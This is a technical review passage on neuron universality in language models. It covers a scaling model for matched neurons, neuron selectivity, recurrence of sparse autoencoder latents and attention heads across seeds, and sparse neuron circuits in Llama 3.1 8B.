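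3. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$. In the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly, $s_r$ is the variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else.
4. Isolating a feature is worth $w_r \log(1+s_r)$ to the network, so each further improvement is worth less than the one before.
5. The isolation scores of all features add up to at most $\kappa N$, where $\kappa$ is a constant.

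The logarithm comes from treating a neuron as a noisy measurement of its feature. If signal and noise are both Gaussian, reading the neuron reduces uncertainty about the feature by $\frac{1}{2}\log(1+s_r)$. The limit in the fifth assumption follows if the average variance per neuron is bounded and every neuron has some minimum noise.

The model then assumes that the network divides up its isolation in the most valuable way. At that point, nothing is gained by taking a little isolation from one feature and giving it to another, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ must be equal for all features that have any. This gives

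$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad \text{for } r \ge r_0.$$

Features ranked beyond the cutoff $r_0$ have no isolation and exist only in superposition. For large networks, the total limit makes $r_0$ grow in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. The growth is slow because moving the cutoff outward also requires giving more isolation to every feature ahead of it.

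A feature produces a match if its isolation reaches a threshold $\tau$ in both networks. The threshold must be above 1, which means that the feature accounts for more than half of its neuron's variance and no two such features can share a neuron. The number of matches is then

$$R = r_0\,(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta},$$

which also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.67.

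When $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the limit simplifies to $N = (r_0-1)^2$. With a threshold of 3, a matching pair correlates at 0.75 or higher.

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features with some isolation | 101 | 1,001 |
| Features that produce a match | 50 | 500 |
| Matches as a share of neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Isolation of the tenth feature | 101 | 10,019 |

Increasing the number of neurons a hundredfold gives ten times as many matches. The last row shows a second prediction, that the neurons for important features become much purer as the network grows. The average isolation of the remaining features falls toward zero because there are so many of them. Dravid and colleagues call this widening difference the Neuron Polarization Effect.

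The model shows how a power law could arise, but it doesn't predict the observed exponent, since nobody has measured $\beta$ independently. The slower-than-linear growth follows from assuming $\beta > 1$. Dravid and colleagues tested the model in simulations with values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3 and recovered exponents close to $1/\beta$. But they built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons, so the test shows that their matching rule can detect such a pattern but not that training produces it.

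The model should also apply to language models that differ only in seed, which are even more likely to share a list of important features. Its fixed threshold is closer to the cutoff Gurnee and colleagues used than to a rule with no minimum correlation, so it predicts more universal neurons across seeds in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. Instead, the number falls from about 1,530 in small to 1,253 in medium. Unless the model is wrong, this is another sign that GPT-2 small is unusual.

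### Do matching neurons become more selective?

Dravid and colleagues test the predicted polarization in language models using unembedding kurtosis, which is high when a neuron's output affects a small part of the vocabulary. They subtract 3, so a neuron with no preference among tokens scores about zero. As in the Pythia models, the average for matching neurons rises with model size in OPT and Qwen-2.5, while the average for the other neurons stays near zero. They plot these averages but give no table of values.

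Part of the rise could come from width alone. For example, a neuron's output might have a cosine of 0.3 with the unembedding vectors of 100 tokens and about zero with the other 50,000. In a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/32, and the neuron scores about 11 on this measure. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is half as large, so if the neuron still has a cosine of 0.3 with the same 100 tokens, it scores about 88, although it is no more selective. A neuron without such a group of tokens would stay near zero at any width, so greater width could produce the same widening gap.

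Unembedding vectors aren't random directions, so the real effect may be smaller. Counting how many tokens each neuron strongly affects and comparing that number across model sizes would help check this. Comparing matching neurons with other neurons in the same model avoids the problem, and the difference supports the view that recurring neurons are more selective. A few neurons with extreme values could still dominate the averages, so medians would help.

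For vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. The share it judged monosemantic rose with model size among matching neurons and fell among the others. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 was 79 percent accurate at predicting which new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so its judgments are informative but contain many errors.

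### Code, mathematics and a JavaScript neuron

If larger models isolate more features, the additional ones should be less important and often rarer. To look for this, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most activated each matching neuron and sorted them by document type. They then divided each type's share of these passages by its share of the text. For example, code makes up 12 percent of the text, so if 24 percent of the top passages were code, the ratio would be 2.

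In both Pythia and Qwen-2.5, the ratios for code and mathematics rose with model size. In Pythia, the ratios for general prose and conversation fell. Random samples of 1,000 other neurons showed no such shift. All Pythia models trained on the same mixture of text, so the rise in Pythia wasn't caused by larger models getting more code.

The mathematics category contains only DM Mathematics, a collection of automatically generated exercises that makes up 3 percent of the text. Research papers from arXiv count as formal and scientific writing. The shift may therefore show that larger models have more neurons for one very regular format, rather than for mathematics in general.

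Dravid and colleagues also tested whether a matching neuron could be used to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages. They chose the neuron from Pythia-6.9B using only text from the Pile, ranked the functions by its average activation, and kept the highest-ranked 16 million tokens' worth, about the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They did the same with a non-matching neuron from the same layer, for which the passages that activated it most also looked like JavaScript. Then they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript.

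| Selection | F1 score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-matching neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matching neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, which are almost equal here because every selection is the same size. About 98 percent of what the matching neuron selected was JavaScript. This is strong evidence that the neuron is selective, especially because Dravid and colleagues chose it using different text.

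This comparison is much weaker evidence that matching neurons are more selective in general, because it involves only one neuron of each kind. The non-matching neuron scored barely better than chance and tended to select PHP, so it may have been a poor candidate. A fairer test would compare the best matching neuron with the best non-matching one for each of the six languages.

### What only a comparison of seeds can settle

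The shares of matched neurons in this work can't be compared with the 1 to 5 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found. Model families differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, which should reduce the number of matches. The lack of a minimum correlation should increase the number, while the one-to-one rule reduces it. A higher or lower share than in GPT-2 would therefore not measure the effect of changing the seed.

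The trend with size is more likely to carry over, but it is too weak to explain the 2024 results. GPT-2 medium has 2.67 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small. If the number of universal neurons grew as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6, their share would fall from 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small to about 2.8 percent in GPT-2 medium. The measured share in GPT-2 medium was 1.27 percent.

No published study seems to have matched neurons across seeds in a model larger than GPT-2 medium. The PolyPythias include ten runs of Pythia-410M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 medium, so they would allow a useful test at the same size. So far, researchers have used these models for other comparisons. Fehlauer and colleagues compared predictions, and Shi and colleagues checked whether the two runs in each of four 410M pairs place the same inputs close together. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability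 in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines attention heads in Pythia-14M.

Repeating the 2024 search on Pythia-410M would separate three explanations, starting from the 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M:

| Explanation | Expected share | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Size has no effect and GPT-2 small is unusual | 1.26% | about 1,240 |
| The share falls as it does between families, with an exponent of 0.6 | 0.85% | about 840 |
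| The share falls as steeply as it did between the two GPT-2 models | 0.38% | about 380 |

Matching two models takes relatively little compute. Dravid and colleagues needed about 4 GPU-hours for a pair of models of around 100 million parameters, and 192 for a pair of around 30 billion. At the larger sizes, most of the compute would go to training the same model several times.

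## What the low share says about neurons as units of analysis

When only the seed changes, 95 to 99 percent of neurons have no close counterpart. In their January 2024 preprint, Gurnee and colleagues wrote that the low share of universal neurons adds to the evidence that "individual neurons are not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". The June 2024 journal version drops this conclusion. In its place, they write only that about 1 to 5 percent of neurons "pass a certain threshold of universality". They add that a study of a few single neurons leaves out most of what the network computes, and they suggest repeating the experiments on sparse autoencoder features.

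The preprint doesn't spell out how the conclusion follows from the low share. A reconstruction needs at least four premises:

1. A good unit for explaining a model recurs when someone retrains the model from another seed.
2. A neuron with an excess correlation of 0.5 or less has no counterpart in the other models.
3. About 95 to 99 percent of neurons score 0.5 or less.
4. Most behaviors depend mainly on neurons that don't recur.

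Only the third is a measurement.

### No close counterpart, or none at all

The second premise is too strong, because a neuron just below the cutoff can still have a fairly good counterpart, and the search misses features that another model splits over several neurons. However, most neurons in GPT-2 small fail even a more lenient cutoff of 0.4.

The premise about behaviors is harder to judge, because the share of neurons that are universal doesn't measure how much of the computation they do. GPT-2 medium has 1,253 universal neurons, which is plenty for a behavior that needs only a few hundred. Nandan and colleagues' ablation results suggest that universal neurons matter more than expected for their number, but the doubts about the control group make it hard to say how much more.

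### Does a good unit have to recur?

Recurrence matters to anyone who wants to apply a finding beyond the model it came from, and the hope for a periodic table of neural circuits depends on it. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. If researchers train a language model on data about a disease and find a circuit in it, that circuit may be an accident of one training run. It is poor evidence about the disease unless it also appears in models trained from other seeds.

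A neuron has a definite causal role in its own model whether or not it recurs in models trained from other seeds, so someone who wants to explain why that model gave a particular answer may still need to study it. Similarly, two programs can compute the same function with different variables, and a programmer debugging one of them has to follow that program's variables.

There is also a mathematical reason not to require recurrence. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that an autoencoder trained on a random fraction of the data will, as the data grows, learn the same features as one trained on all of it. One of the proof's conditions is that all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. If two different sets of features are equally good, training can reach a best solution and still return a different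 set each time. The same should be true of neurons. The first premise assumes that a model has one best set of units, and nobody has shown that for GPT-2.

### Sparse autoencoder features

If recurrence were the right test, it should also apply to the alternatives to neurons, mainly the latents of sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed largely because neurons are polysemantic. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained from different seeds shared only 42 percent of their latents in Pythia-160M and 30 percent in Llama 3 8B. They conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a practically useful way but does not list the features the model really uses.

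The share of latents that recur across seeds depends heavily on the autoencoder's design and training. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the overlap fell when the autoencoder had more latents or when more could be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher in an older design that uses a penalty to keep activations sparse than in the TopK design, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token. Earlier studies of the older design found more than 90 percent of latents shared between seeds in GPT-2, though with smaller autoencoders.

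Gerasimov and colleagues measured this on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a latent with a similar output vector (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of them. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

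On average, two of these autoencoders share 75 percent of their latents, so this figure can be compared with the 42 percent for Pythia-160M. Part of the difference probably comes from the matching rules, since Paulo and Belrose required the input vectors to match as well. Their autoencoders also had twice as many latents, which lowers the overlap.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then leveled off at about 8 percent.

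Their comparison of designs raises a problem for the first premise. With about 60 latents active per token, 81 percent of the older design's latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but it explained only 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for TopK. Choosing between the two by recurrence alone would therefore favor the less accurate one. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and trained the resulting autoencoder briefly. It was much more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance.

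Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap between usefulness and recurrence when they varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. For Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million, yet only 2 percent of its latents closely matched a latent in the reference. The share was 29 percent for an autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens.

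Recurrence still has some value as a check. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. In the trained model, removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more of the unstable latents because those are active less often and less strongly.

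Unstable latents can still reflect structure that the runs share. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data that had 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the latents they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe points in a plane about equally well.

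The neurons that recur across seeds also seem to respond to different content from the latents that recur. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases, grammatical constructions or broader meanings. The most common family of universal neurons responds to single words and parts of words. The difference may come partly from depth, since those neurons are mostly in the first two layers and the autoencoders were trained on layer 7.

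### Features in different language models

All these autoencoder experiments keep the language model fixed. Gurnee and colleagues retrained the whole model, a much larger change. The higher percentages for latents therefore don't show that latents recur more reliably than neurons.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared latents from different language models, such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. Much as in the search for universal neurons, they first paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then tested whether latents in one model were related to each other in similar ways to their partners in the other. For example, if the output vectors for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model,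 their partners should be close together in the other. The measures ignore rotation because each model has its own coordinate system.

Lan and colleagues found high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, compared with random pairings. But they had first removed pairs of latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, as well as pairs whose top five tokens shared no keyword. Removing the first group raised the scores significantly. The result therefore describes latents that already have a plausible partner, and it gives no share of latents to compare with the 1 to 5 percent for neurons.

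In Gurnee and colleagues' terms, this is evidence for representational universality, whereas their own study tests implementation universality. Neurons, too, might score higher on a test like this, because it allows differences that would count as failures in a search for individual matches.

### Attention heads

Attention heads are the other common unit in circuit research, and Bali and colleagues tested them by retraining whole models from different seeds. They used 26 model designs with 2 to 12 layers, and trained 50 models of each smaller design and five of each design the size of GPT-2 small.

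A head's attention pattern on a prompt is a matrix of the weights each token places on itself and on earlier tokens. To measure a head's stability, Bali and colleagues compared its matrices with those of each head in the same layer of another model. They averaged the cosine similarity of each pair of heads over 100 prompts, kept the highest average, and then averaged these best scores over all the other models. In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, mean stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The drop in the middle layers was larger in deeper models.

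A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of heads recur, because the measure has no cutoff for counting a head as recurring and no baseline for the similarity of unrelated heads, which can be high. Suppose two heads each put 80 percent of their attention on the first token and the other 20 percent on one later token, which is different for each head. Their cosine similarity for that row of the matrix is $0.64/0.68$, or about 0.94, although they get their information about the text from different tokens. The first row is also identical for every head, because the first token can attend only to itself. This row counts for more in a short prompt, which may partly explain why stability fell sharply as Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens.

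| Unit | What the new seed changes | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 | The whole model | Share with excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.3% (medium), 4.2% (small) |
| Latents for Pythia-160M | Only the autoencoder | Share with matching input and output vectors | 42% |
| Latents for GPT-2 | Only the autoencoder | Average share with matching output vectors | 75% |
| Heads in an eight-layer model | The whole model | Average similarity of the best match | 0.70 to 1.0, by layer |

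The results for heads are more useful for testing whether important units recur. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important, the opposite of the result for autoencoder latents. This is weak evidence, because the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

Stability also depended on the training method. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with the optimizer Adam and with AdamW, a variant that handles weight decay separately from the gradient. The heads of the deeper models were substantially more stable with AdamW, although the models predicted text about equally well with either optimizer. So a low recurrence rate may partly reflect how the models were trained, and not only the kind of unit.

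### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of neurons that could account for a behavior in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

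Let $m$ be the average difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb. To test a circuit $C$, Arora and colleagues fix every neuron outside it at its average activation and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the value for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with all neurons fixed. If the intact model scores 4.0, the model with all neurons fixed scores 0.5 and the circuit scores 3.8, faithfulness is $3.3/3.5$, or about 94 percent. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the neurons inside the circuit and leaves the others free. It should be near zero, since otherwise the remaining neurons can still produce the behavior.

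To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues pair each sentence with one in which the subject has the other number, such as "The secretary near the cars". They score each neuron by

$$\Delta v \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in its activation between the two sentences and the derivative estimates how strongly $m$ responds to it. They tried two ways of computing the derivative. Integrated gradients averages it over several steps between the two activations. RelP computes it once, in a version of the model whose nonlinear parts act as fixed multipliers.

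With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder latents. RelP closed the remaining gap. With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons, or about 0.04 percent, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on sentences that Arora and colleagues had not used to choose them. The number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because the same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts twice.

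The hundredfold difference is expected if neurons are a privileged basis, because the output matrix mixes them and nothing singles out the coordinates of the result. Earlier circuit studies had compared autoencoder latents with these output coordinates, so part of the case against neurons came from tests that didn't use neurons. Arora and colleagues found a similar advantage for neurons over output coordinates in two Gemma 2 models.

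They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer, and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

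This is good evidence that single neurons can help explain what a model does, but it covers only a few behaviors, most of them simple. The agreement circuits also leave out the attention layers, which have to carry information from the subject to the verb. In the capitals study, Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand after excluding 12 that are always active. They acknowledge that full circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

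Useful neurons also don't always have a single meaning. One neuron in the agreement circuit has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive activations on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A researcher can measure its effect on English agreement precisely without a simple description of everything it responds to.

### Why small circuits are compatible with a low share

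Arora and colleagues measure how much neurons contribute to behavior within one model, while excess correlation measures whether a neuron has a counterpart in another. Neither result constrains the other much. If only 1 percent of Llama's neurons were universal, that would still be about 4,600, more than 20 times the size of the agreement circuit, so anywhere from none to all of the circuit's 200 neurons could be universal. Even if a Llama trained from another seed needed a different 200, the original 200 would still explain the original model.

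To test which is closer to the truth, researchers could find the neurons responsible for subject–verb agreement in one of the five GPT-2 medium models and count how many are universal. In a circuit of 200 neurons, they would expect two or three by chance. A count of 100 would mean that this behavior depends largely on neurons that recur, so researchers could infer little about it from the low overall share. If the count were near chance, they would have to work out the explanation again for each model, at least at the level of neurons.

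The circuit might contain many more than 200 neurons, because GPT-2 lacks the gated neurons of Llama and Gemma. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may help models represent more features while keeping activations sparse. If the circuit is that large, neurons could be good units of analysis for newer models but poor ones for GPT-2, whatever share of them recurs across seeds.
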